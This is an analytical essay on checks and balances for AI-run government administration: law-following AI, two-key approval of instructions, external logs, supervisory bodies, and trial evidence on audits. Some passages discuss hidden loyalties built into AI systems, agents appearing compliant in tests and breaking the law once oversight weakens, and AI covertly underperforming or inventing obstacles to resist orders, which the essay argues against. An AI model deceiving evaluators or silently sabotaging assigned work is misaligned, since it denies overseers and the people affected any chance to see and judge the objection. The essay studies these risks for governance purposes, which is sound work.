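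Judges have a weaker claim to decide when a ruling commits large sums of public money, because they do not have to find the money elsewhere in the budget. Judge Twala reached a reasonable compromise by correcting the definition of income directly, which is ordinary legal work, and leaving the government to propose the size of the grant. The order also allowed the organisations to return to the same court if the government's plans fell short, so they would not have to start a new case each time the agency changed its system.

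## Dividing control of automated administration between institutions

Orders from a court or a president have no effect until officials carry them out. Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people who could refuse. AI systems that did those people's work could end this dependence, and several lawyers and AI researchers argue that this would remove an unwritten check on government.

### Refusal as a check

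The argument has four premises:

1. A government can do little without the cooperation of many people.
2. Some of those people will refuse, delay or report an unlawful order.
3. AI systems that replace them will not do so unless someone designs them to.
4. Governments will replace enough people for this to matter.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue from history that rulers had reason to educate citizens and extend their rights because states needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Governments that depend on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone overthrowing a constitutional government has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but a leader whose AI systems were loyal only to that leader would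 need far fewer. Davidson and colleagues also warn that insiders could build hidden loyalties into a system.

South Korea provides recent evidence that refusal can work. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but lawmakers got in and voted against the decree within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

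Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* explains why officials sometimes refuse illegal orders. The law protects them from dismissal if they refuse, a later president may prosecute them if they obey, and they have moral commitments. They can also leak, as people did about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. By default, an AI system has none of these motives, and its builders will design it to keep government secrets.

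The number of federal employees also limits a president's control. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, recalls from working at the Justice Department that the federal bureaucracy is very hard to govern, mainly because nobody can closely direct millions of people. AI could apply the president's preferences to every decision. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that a leader could then change the government's behaviour at once, without replacing anybody.

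A simple calculation shows what is lost. Suppose an unlawful order needs 500 officials, each with an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993, or about 99 percent

If 500 officials each have a 1 percent chance of reporting an improper order, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 99 percent. Real officials influence one another, so the true figure is lower, but a varied workforce still has many more chances to produce one person who objects than 500 copies of one AI model. The copies will tend to react alike, so the chance that any of them reports the order stays close to 1 percent.

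### Objections to the premises

Officials have often obeyed. In the Dutch childcare case, Sandra Palmen's warning stayed inside the tax authority for years, and hundreds of tribunal rulings did not lead Australian officials to stop Robodebt. Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s suggest that this is partly because people resist more readily when they see others resist. When an experimenter told 40 people to give a stranger electric shocks, 26 went up to what they believed was the maximum. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 went that far. People are more likely to see others resist outside a parliament surrounded by troops than in an office processing debt letters, so refusal is probably a better protection against a coup than against a bad benefits system.

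Officials can also obstruct an elected government's lawful programme. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) repeats the common complaint that the bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire. The argument for letting officials resist orders is much stronger if it covers only unlawful orders, since voters are entitled to have lawful ones carried out.

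Automated administration still requires some human cooperation, because somebody has to build and maintain the software. In *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, Nouws (2026) describes how discretion moves from front-line staff to the people who design the system, and adds that public servants underestimate their influence over such systems as long as they don't think of themselves as designers. A few designers could still refuse to cooperate, but a determined leader could replace them more easily than a whole department.

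It is also unclear how fast governments will replace officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states, lower costs and the appeal of staff without independent power bases to push them towards it. About half of the AI uses that American agencies listed for 2025 were in operation or in pilots, according to the Washington Examiner, but many are minor tools that replace nobody. Robodebt is a better warning, because it removed most of the people who might have noticed that a debt made no sense, and did so without advanced AI. Staff had checked about 20,000 income discrepancies a year by hand, and automation raised this to about 20,000 a week at its peak.

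### What governments have tried

Several proposals would replace the lost check with a deliberately designed one. Most have some precedent, usually on a small scale or for a different purpose.

| Proposal | What already exists | What exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | AI companies tell their models to follow the law | Legal duties for AI agents in government |
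| Changes to instructions that need two institutions' approval | A Dutch prosecutor approves each profile for a police search algorithm | The same rule for an agency's AI in general |
| Logs held outside the executive | Estonians can see online which bodies looked up much of their data | An outside archive of everything an agency's AI does |
| A separate supervisory branch | Taiwan's Control Yuan supervises officials | A branch with power over government AI |
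| AI for legislatures and courts | General tools that search and summarise records | Legal rules built around such tools |

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A law-following AI would refuse to break the law even if the agency using it, or the president, told it to. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to exclude agents from certain government roles unless they demonstrably follow the law. They think AI models can already read and reason about statutes and could consult lawyers in hard cases, so programmers would no longer have to translate statutes into code, which earlier scholars assumed was necessary.

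In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacy withholds medicine from a disrespectful prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner could not sue it, because the statute covers only persons. The state would be immune, and the medical staff would not be liable because the AI had deceived them. A legislature could close this gap more simply by letting people sue the state for what its software does. But money would not restore the prisoner's sight, which is a good reason to want a system that refuses to forge the note.

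The proposal's main weakness is that someone has to tell the AI what the law is. Lawfare describes the growing use of opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to give legally dubious actions effective immunity. An AI that treated those opinions as authoritative would not refuse any action that the president's lawyers had approved.

A law-following system would also carry out cruel laws. Until October 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court agreed that parents had to repay the whole childcare allowance, so such a system would have kept demanding the money. Rozenshtein describes a similar problem with enforcement. Congress set harsh penalties expecting officials to overlook minor violations, but software could pursue every one, for example by starting proceedings against everybody who overstays a visa. People would be punished far more than Congress intended, even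 though no official had broken the law.

It is also hard to tell whether a system would really refuse. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts much of the legal theory but worries that an agent could appear to comply during tests and break the law once oversight weakened. Research on the idea is at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that more than forty scholars met to advance the research agenda, and is not meant to present a consensus.

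Governments could instead ban AI agents from sensitive work. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position but doubt a broad ban would be wise. It would deprive citizens of better services, rival states might not follow, and regulators may need trusted AI to supervise systems too complex for unaided people. These are better arguments against banning all government AI than against keeping it out of a few roles, such as commanding police.

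#### Why silent resistance is not a check

An AI model might also fail to carry out an order without openly refusing it, for example by abandoning a working solution or inventing obstacles. That would count against the premise that AI will simply obey, but it would not be very reassuring. An official who refuses openly gives a superior the chance to reconsider and a court something to judge. If a model doubted a benefits policy and quietly processed claims badly, claimants would suffer and nobody would know there was an objection to consider.

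The soldiers in Seoul also held back without openly refusing, so covert resistance by people can be valuable. But investigators could question them afterwards, and parliament and the Constitutional Court ruled on the orders within months. An agency could reproduce some of this scrutiny by requiring its AI to record every refusal with a reason and send the record to an outside body. It should also test the model on the same tasks described in different ways, because the record will not show covert underperformance.

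### Two approvals and an outside log

An agency may be able to change an AI system's behaviour by editing one line of its standing instructions, whereas changing the behaviour of thousands of officials takes memos, meetings and training, any of which may leak. Under a two-institution rule, the agency could write the new line, but the system would not run it until a second institution, such as a court or an independent commission, approved it. Engineers can enforce this with digital signatures, so that the software loads only instructions signed with both institutions' keys.

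The rule has to specify which changes need approval, or the second institution will have to review too many trivial ones. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a similar threshold for American law, a "material-model-change trigger", which would require a public process when an update amounts to amending the rule that the system applies. Counting changed outcomes would work better than counting changed words. If an agency adds the five words "treat irregular deposits as income" and reruns 10,000 old claims, it may find that 600 people would lose their benefit.

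An agency could get around the rule by leaving the instructions alone and changing the data or documents that the model reads, so the signatures must cover these sources too. The second institution may also approve everything, especially if the same party controls both. In the United States, a congressional committee could not hold the second key, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must pass a law to block executive action and cannot let one chamber do it alone. Congress could still write the limits into a statute or make them a condition of the money for buying the system.

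A log held outside the executive would show what the system did. For each action, the software would record the version of the instructions, the data, the output and the time, and immediately send a copy to a court or auditor. Each entry can contain a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so if anyone later alters or deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match.

A full copy would put millions of people's files in a second place where thieves or officials could misuse them. The outside body could instead hold only the fingerprints while the agency keeps the files. This would reveal tampering, but the agency could still refuse to hand over the contents, so a court would need power to compel it. The log also covers only the systems connected to it. Officials could hide something by using another tool, so auditors should compare the log with payments, arrests and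 other results.

Lawfare suggests investigating other designs, including AI that reports abuses to Congress, updates committees in real time or complies automatically with court orders. Automatic compliance would be the most useful of these to people affected by a decision, because software could stop thousands of payments before a judge had read the first complaint. It would need strong protection against forged orders.

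### A separate supervisory branch

Sun Yat-sen, the first provisional president of the Republic of China, wanted five branches of government instead of three. One would hold a "control" power to supervise officials, an idea with roots in imperial China. Sun feared that a legislature would overuse impeachment when its majority opposed the president and never use it when the majority and the president belonged to the same party. Taiwan adopted part of the model, and its Control Yuan can impeach and censure officials, conduct audits and propose corrective measures.

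In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons applies this idea to government AI. A supervisory body could stop a system, restrict where an agency uses it or require changes to its development, within limits set by law. Agencies would also need specific legislation before using AI that makes consequential predictions, instead of buying it like word-processing software. The main political argument would then take place in the legislature, and the supervisory body would enforce the result.

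Taiwan's experience shows that a separate branch can still depend on the others. Sun Yat-sen wanted voters to elect the members of the Control Yuan, the oversight branch, but in Taiwan the president nominates them and the legislature confirms them. From 2005 to 2008 the Control Yuan had no members because the legislature would not vote on the president's nominees. Letting existing members stay in office until their successors arrived would have been a simple way to prevent the gap.

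Since few countries will rewrite their constitutions for this purpose, Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests an ordinary agency. The legislature would appoint its board, and nobody could dismiss the members without good cause. Such an agency has become much harder to create in the United States. Caputo recounts that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The Government Accountability Office answers to Congress, so it could audit systems and perhaps keep their logs. But the Court held in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official it can remove, so the office could not order an agency to switch a system off. American reformers would have to rely on courts for such orders.

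### AI for legislatures, courts and auditors

Outside bodies need to understand what they are supervising, but the expertise governments need to handle complex problems also makes their decisions harder for outsiders to judge. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Since the first modern American regulator began work in 1887, the main legal response has been to require more records and procedures. In a recent revision of the limit on fine-particle pollution, the responsible agency took three years to change one number, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction.

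Caputo argues that AI can reduce the effort needed to understand such a record. A court could ask a model which assumptions a decision depends on, and a legislative committee could have one sort 10,000 refusal letters by reason and find those that cite a repealed rule. Staff would then check a sample by hand.

Agencies would keep a dossier on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each AI system they used in a decision. Judges would rely less on an agency's claim to expertise and more on evidence that it had audited its AI against set standards, which Caputo calls "deference to audit". One audit could support many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. But courts might defer to weak audits. Employers in New York chose their own auditors and published suspiciously good results, so judges should defer only to auditors whom the agency did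 not select.

Better tools also cannot replace access to records. An AI system could have found the pattern in the 431 Robodebt rulings within minutes, but the tribunal had not published them. A legislature should secure the right to an agency's records before it buys software to read them.

#### Who chooses what officials read

An overseer who relies on AI summaries gives power to whoever controls the summaries. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) illustrates this with Chinese emperors, who had the final say but could not read everything. After a major rebellion, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports went first, and eventually had more influence than the chancellor without needing to falsify anything. Search and ranking software has the same power over a minister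 or judge who reads only the top results.

Niu also examines data on several countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that governments with more administrative capacity and digitisation had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after accounting for growth in each country's AI sector. Niu suggests that these governments may absorb failures internally, where the public cannot see them. But they may simply have fewer failures. Because the data cannot separate the two explanations, the historical evidence is more persuasive than the statistical evidence.

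Caputo and Niu disagree about the same tool, and which of them is right depends on how overseers use it. Each summary should link to the original documents and list what the software left out. Staff should also read some files chosen at random rather than by the software's ranking. A committee that uses a different supplier from the agency it oversees is more likely to notice what the agency's model misses.

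### Suppliers that hold public power

A company that runs an agency's AI can change how the agency treats people by updating the model, and it decides which requests the model refuses. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a centre of power in their own right, alongside people, the state and companies, and proposes that each check the others. Continuing to hold suppliers responsible would be safer, because they could otherwise blame their products.

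Companies might resist an abusive government, and Lawfare reports government attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against misuse by the state. But a supplier that wants another contract has a reason to comply, and nobody elected it to decide which government orders are acceptable. A company's refusal is useful as a last barrier, but a legislature should write the limits into law so that they do not depend on whether one company refuses.

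Indiana's dispute with IBM shows how hard it is for a state to correct a supplier after signing a contract. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year contract, eventually worth about $1.3 billion, to modernise its welfare system. Call centres and scanned documents replaced much of local caseworkers' work. Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that Indiana denied more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54 percent more than between 2001 and 2003.

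Indiana cancelled its contract with IBM in October 2009, and each side sued the other. In 2012 a judge awarded IBM about $52 million but said that neither party deserved to win. Indiana's supreme court held in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract, and a year later another judge ordered the company to pay the state a net $78 million. The rulings settled what the state and IBM owed each other, but the people who had lost food stamps or medical cover were not parties to the case.

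A contract for government AI should therefore settle several matters in advance:

- the supplier gives notice of every model update and keeps the old version available until the agency has tested the new one
- auditors can test the system and read its logs, with trade secrets protected by confidentiality instead of by refusing access
- only named people can change the instructions or the model's refusals
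- the agency receives its data and rules in a form that another supplier can use
- the supplier helps to run the service during a handover

These contract terms are of little use if no other supplier exists. Buying from two suppliers costs more, but it gives the agency a credible alternative and makes it less likely that every office will make the same error.

Public ownership or open code would reduce this dependence further. An agency that holds the code and the trained model can keep a version unchanged, let outsiders inspect it and move it to another host. Amsterdam owned Smart Check, so it could give journalists the code without asking a vendor. However, an agency that controls a model can retrain it to stop refusing unlawful orders, so public ownership may leave the public less protected from the state unless a second institution has to sign every new version.

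### A state too strong or too weak

Each additional approval makes abuse harder but also slows ordinary government. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) discusses this trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. The paper uses an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state too powerful to restrain and one too weak to govern. AGI could strengthen surveillance and control, or it could give private groups such capable tools that the state loses its authority.

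Government agencies already cause harm when they are too weak to act effectively. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. Requiring more approvals would not have helped. Claimants also suffer when a benefits agency cannot pay on time.

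The strictest controls should apply to automated decisions that let the state take something away from people. Software should need approval from two institutions before it can stop payments in bulk, select homes to search or direct armed force. An agency should not need a second institution's approval to restore a payment or translate a letter.

Emergencies need a separate rule. Rozenshtein imagines a 48-hour cyberattack that leads to surveillance that never ends. A government could be allowed to act with one key for three days, after which the software would automatically drop the emergency instructions unless the second institution signed an extension.

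## Testing whether audits and citizen oversight work

An agency could adopt every check described so far and still not know whether any of them prevents wrongful decisions. Most of the evidence on automated systems comes from case studies, such as those of Amsterdam's Participation Council and New York's law on hiring tools. Case studies can show how a check failed, but not how many errors a stronger one would have prevented. Governments usually introduce a system or a check everywhere at once, which leaves no comparison group, and few agencies measure how many of their decisions are wrong. Researchers also hear mostly about systems that caused a scandal.

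To estimate a check's effect, researchers need to compare places that have it with similar places that don't. They have done this in trials on village roads and rural clinics, choosing at random which places got the check so that the two groups differed only by chance. These trials are the nearest substitute for tests of checks on automated decisions, although most took place in poor rural areas and none of those below involved software.

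### Audits of Indonesian roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared official audits with public participation in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a road with government money. Before construction, officials in 283 villages learned that the state audit agency would inspect their project, while the chance of an audit in the other villages was about 4 percent. In a separate random draw, about two-thirds of the villages each received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials account for the money, and half of these villages also got anonymous comment forms.

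To measure theft, engineers dug holes in each finished road, estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and asked about local prices and wages. They compared the resulting cost estimate with the village's accounts. Some material always disappears during construction, so the team built four short test roads from measured quantities to find out how much loss was normal.

About 19.2 percent of road spending was missing in villages certain to be audited, compared with 27.7 percent in other villages, a reduction of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30 percent. The estimate is somewhat fragile because one way of comparing similar districts reduces it to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. When Olken included culverts and other minor works, the reduction was about 9 points by every method. Villages that auditors had already visited did no better than those still waiting, so the expectation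 of an audit apparently mattered more than any corrections the auditors imposed.

The auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but most were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which do not prove theft. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The auditors did not check who was hired, so some officials may have switched to this kind of favouritism.

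The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent but reduced missing money by only 2 or 3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. In villages that received invitations without comment forms, missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, but missing materials did not fall. Workers had more reason to defend their own pay than anyone had to check materials such as gravel.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2020), Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalysed Olken's data and found that participation worked better where there was no audit. The table shows the average share of spending that was missing.

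| | No certain audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations sent home through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Invitations alone did almost as well as an audit alone and were nearly three times as cost-effective, but adding them to an audit brought no further benefit. Residents of audited villages attended and spoke at meetings less, perhaps because they left the job to the auditors. The finding is promising but tentative, because it depends on fairly small groups of villages. Invitations also made little difference when neighbourhood heads handed them out, probably because the heads favoured their supporters.

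### Community monitoring of clinics

The best-known success for citizen oversight comes from Uganda. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2007) describes a trial in 50 communities across nine districts. In the communities chosen for the programme, residents learned how their clinic compared with others and with the government's standard, then agreed on improvements with the staff. *Social Accountability* (Fox, 2015), a review of 25 quantitative evaluations, reports that the trial's programme reduced infant mortality by 33 percent and increased outpatient visits by 20 percent.

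Donato and Garcia Mosqueira reproduced the original results in *Power to the people?*. In a later version, *Information Improves Provider Behaviour* (2018), they concluded that staff behaviour and use of the clinics had changed, but had reservations about some other results. Reanalysing the same data can reveal calculation errors, but not whether the programme would work again.

Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) tested that in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, using a programme closely modelled on the earlier one and covering 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. Twenty months after it began, residents were not monitoring staff more closely or using the centres more, and child mortality had not fallen. The quality of treatment improved by 0.07 standard deviations, about a third of the effect size researchers conventionally call small. Much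 of this improvement came from centres running out of key drugs less often.

Conditions had changed between the two trials. In 2004, when the first programme began, 117 of every 1,000 Ugandan children died before age five, compared with 59 in 2014. Simple improvements may save more lives where care is worse, and in the larger trial child mortality did fall in the areas where it had been highest. Chance may also have inflated the first result, since that trial covered only 50 communities. The later programme also failed to reach most people. About 100 residents attended the average community meeting, but fewer than 20 percent of households surveyed in those villages had heard of the meetings.

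Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transparency and Accountability Programs Improve Health?*, tested a looser approach to improving care for mothers and newborns in Indonesia and Tanzania, with 100 treated and 100 comparison communities in each country. Facilitators supplied information about local care, and residents decided for themselves what to do. On average, the programme had no significant effect on how much care women used or what it included. R4D, which helped design the trials, reports that most intermediate outcomes did not improve either. The programme may have worked in a few communities, but trials of this size would very likely have detected a large general benefit.

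Raffler and colleagues read *The impact of community-based monitoring on public service delivery* (Mogues, Van Campenhout and colleagues, 2023) as showing that official public forums in Uganda, where citizens question local officials, also had weak effects. Residents could not dismiss a nurse or cut a budget in any of these programmes. The disappointing results are therefore evidence against the effectiveness of information and meetings, but much weaker evidence about oversight by citizens with real authority.

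### Brazil's audit lottery and participatory budgeting

Brazil's federal government used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal funds. *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary by the Brazilian research institute IDP, counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so nearly 300 were repeat audits. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) uses these repeat audits to estimate that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made subsequent legal action 20 percent more likely.

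That 8 percent is a share of the existing corruption, so it is much smaller than Olken's 8.5 percentage points. The two studies also measure different things, because Indonesian officials knew an audit was coming, whereas Brazilian officials had already been audited and might not be again. An agency that wants the larger effect should probably promise future audits rather than rely on past ones.

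Because a lottery decided which municipalities were audited, honest ones were no more likely to be chosen than corrupt ones. But researchers measured later corruption through further audits, so officials who had only become better at hiding it would look more honest. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, report that the audits helped to remove corrupt politicians but did little to change the behaviour of bureaucrats. In the short run, only management practices improved, and only in highly corrupt municipalities.

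The evidence on participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how a city spends its money, is more open to dispute. Fox describes two Brazilian studies which found that municipalities using it spent a larger share of their budgets on health and sanitation and had lower infant mortality, after accounting for budget per person. But these municipalities were not chosen at random. In 2000, 169 of 5,561 municipalities used participatory budgeting, and they contained 27 percent of the population, so on average they were about 12 times as large as the rest. Large cities differ from small towns in many ways that affect infant mortality. A mayor who cares about poor residents may be more likely both to introduce participatory budgeting and to spend money on clinics. Comparing each city with its own past would account for its size, but not for a change of mayor.

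### Whether citizens need an authority behind them

Fox explains the mixed record by saying that citizens' complaints ("voice") work when the state is able and willing to act on them ("teeth"). Most of the failed programmes gave people information in the hope that citizens would organise and officials would listen. Fox argues that the more successful ones also made it safer to complain and gave officials a reason to respond.

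This explanation fits Olken's trial better than the usual summary, that audits work and participation does not. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, but the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting. The audits seemed to work best where the village head faced re-election within two years. However, every audit included a public reading, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the inspection from that of the publicity.

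Fox describes a trial in India whose setting is closer to a benefits office. Officials ignored most poor people who only applied for food ration cards. Applicants who also filed an official request for information about their application consistently got a card, and only bribery was as effective. The law allows fines for officials who ignore such requests. In Raffler and colleagues' trial, the improvement in treatment was nearly twice as large where government health officials attended the meetings, but the officials chose which meetings to attend and may have picked better-run areas. In *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management*, Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues compare monitoring by government and by residents in Ethiopia, and also present their results as support for government oversight.

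Buntaine and Daniels (2020), in *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, tested this approach in 91 villages around a Ugandan national park. Each village was entitled to a project funded by a share of the park's entrance fees, but officials often diverted the money. In 46 villages, residents learned by phone how much money the government had approved and reported whether the project was making progress. The park's chief warden certified summaries of these reports and had them delivered every month to the three district administrators, who could discipline the officials responsible.

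The projects did not improve. All three administrators later said they had not seen the reports, although the wildlife authority had confirmation that the reports had arrived. Buntaine and Daniels suspect the administrators avoided learning about problems they would then have had to fix. On three projects, residents who had learned the approved amount complained openly and in person, and officials were dismissed, transferred or disciplined as a result.

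Fox's account is therefore incomplete, because connecting complaints to an authority with power is not enough if that authority can ignore them. Senior Australian officials likewise failed to stop the Robodebt scheme despite hundreds of tribunal rulings against it. A duty to respond publicly by a set date makes it harder for officials to claim they didn't know about a problem, which is a better argument for the duty than any general belief in transparency.

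Two other results fit Fox's theory poorly. Björkman and Svensson's programme apparently succeeded without giving residents formal power over staff, though communities did replace more than a third of the local oversight committees. Gonzalez and colleagues found that invitations stopped helping once an audit was certain, although under Fox's theory the two should reinforce each other. The theory is also hard to disprove, because a supporter can always say that a failed programme had too little power to impose penalties. Anyone testing it should specify in advance who can impose what penalty, and how quickly.

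### What carries over to software

The trials give good reason to announce audits before an agency makes its decisions, and to audit more than the obvious target. A benefits agency that expects an audit of its risk model might move doubtful decisions to a spreadsheet, much as Javanese officials may have moved from theft to hiring relatives. Software auditors may also fill their reports with findings about missing documents. These findings have some value, since villages with better administrative scores in Olken's trial had less money missing, but auditors should still report how many people the agency wronged.

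Citizen participation probably carries over least well to automated decisions. Villagers can see that a road is thin or that a clinic is closed, but a person with a wrong risk score may not know the score exists. Those who do know will mostly defend their own claim, as the road workers defended their wages, and leave it to others to pursue faults that affect everybody. Giving people specific facts can help. The Ugandan residents who got results knew how much money their village should have received, and a claimant who sees the income figure the software used is in a similar position.

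Software auditors have advantages that Olken's engineers lacked. If the agency keeps complete logs and every version of its software, an auditor can re-run all of last year's cases, whereas the engineers took samples from each road. Correcting one rule can also correct thousands of decisions. But re-running a case shows only what the software does with the recorded facts. If the file wrongly lists a claimant as employed, the software will produce the same wrong answer again, so someone still has to check the facts with the claimant.

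Software also makes trials harder in one respect, because all the offices of an agency may use one central model, whereas hundreds of villages can each have a different check. If auditors in half the offices get a faulty rule corrected, the other half benefit too, and the audits will wrongly appear to have had no effect when the two halves are compared.

### A test plan

If a benefits agency with 40 offices wants to know whether a new team of independent reviewers catches wrongful refusals, outsiders should measure the results against a threshold set in advance, as in a pilot. Raffler and colleagues used household surveys instead of the clinics' own records of visits, partly because the programme might have changed how carefully staff kept those records.

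#### Planted errors and known errors

Test files with known errors, already suggested for checking human review, serve the same purpose as Olken's test roads. They should include correct refusals too, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every decision would get a perfect score. Suppose an outsider writes 100 wrong refusals and 100 correct ones, each with a hidden marker that blocks any payment. If reviewers reverse 60 of the wrong refusals and 10 of the correct ones, the estimated share of errors they catch is 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, but they also overturn 10 percent of the correct refusals.

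Some tests should check whether auditors can find faults in the system rather than errors in individual case files. The evaluator could give auditors a copy of the software with a faulty rule added, such as one that treats all deposits as wages, and see whether they trace the wrong results back to that rule.

Planted errors cover only mistakes that someone thought of, so the evaluator also needs to recheck a random sample of real refusals, both contested and uncontested. If 100 of 1,000 refusals from a year ago were wrong and the agency had already corrected 12 of them, its ordinary checks corrected 12 percent of the errors. The agency should correct the other 88 at once.

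#### Speed, recommendations and groups

The time to a system-wide fix runs from the first complaint that identifies a fault until the agency has corrected the software, re-run the old cases and paid everyone it owes. The average time for completed fixes can mislead because it leaves out faults that are still open. If an agency fixes six faults in 30 days each and leaves four others open for a year, its average is still 30 days. The share of all faults fixed within 90 days is 60 percent in this example, because the four open faults count in the total.

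The share of an oversight body's recommendations that are adopted shows whether it has any influence, but only if someone confirms that the agency made each change. For example, the Australian government's acceptance of the Robodebt recommendations is weak evidence of how many it carried out. The evaluator should also report every result by group, since reviewers might correct most errors for people who write fluent letters but few for everyone else.

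All these figures are open to manipulation, some much more than others.

| Figure | How an agency could make it look better | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Learn to recognise the test files | Outsiders write new files each time |
| Known errors corrected | Look for fewer errors | A fixed number of random rechecks |
| Time to a system-wide fix | Close the complaint and open a new one | Outsiders date the first complaint and re-run old cases |
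| Recommendations adopted | Accept easy ones and promise to study the rest | Count completed changes and list the important ones separately |
| Results by group | Merge small groups or leave people unclassified | Fix the groups in advance and publish the missing data |

The share of recommendations that an agency adopts is probably the easiest measure to manipulate, because oversight members who want to seem influential may recommend only what the agency already plans to do. Counts of complaints and completed audits are even less useful, since a rise in either could mean that the check is working or that the system is getting worse.

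#### Introducing the check in stages

The agency probably cannot hire reviewers for all 40 offices at once, so it can choose the order by lottery. Ten offices start immediately and ten more join every three months. At each stage, the evaluator compares offices that have reviewers with offices still waiting, on the same dates, so that a change in the law or the economy affects both groups. Offices that share managers should start together because officials talk to one another, which is also why Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts. The lottery should not delay anything the law already guarantees, such as the right to appeal.

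The number of offices matters more than the number of files, because decisions made by the same staff tend to resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the total number of files by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of files from each office, and ρ measures how similar decisions within an office are, from 0 to 1. With 100 files per office and ρ at 0.02, the divisor is 2.98, so 4,000 files provide as much information as about 1,340 unrelated ones. Halfway through, with 20 offices in each group, the trial would usually detect a fall in wrong refusals from 10 percent to 5 percent, but probably miss a fall to 8 percent.

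A larger agency could also test whether audits and complaints make each other more effective. It would randomly assign each office to receive audits, better complaint procedures, both or neither, as Olken's design did with villages. With 40 offices, each of the four groups would have only ten, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

Where every office uses the same model, the government can hold a lottery among systems instead, as Brazil did among municipalities. An auditor draws a few high-stakes systems each year and, in later years, compares those already audited with those facing their first audit. The auditor should keep audited systems in the draw, because an agency that knows it won't be audited again has less reason to be careful.
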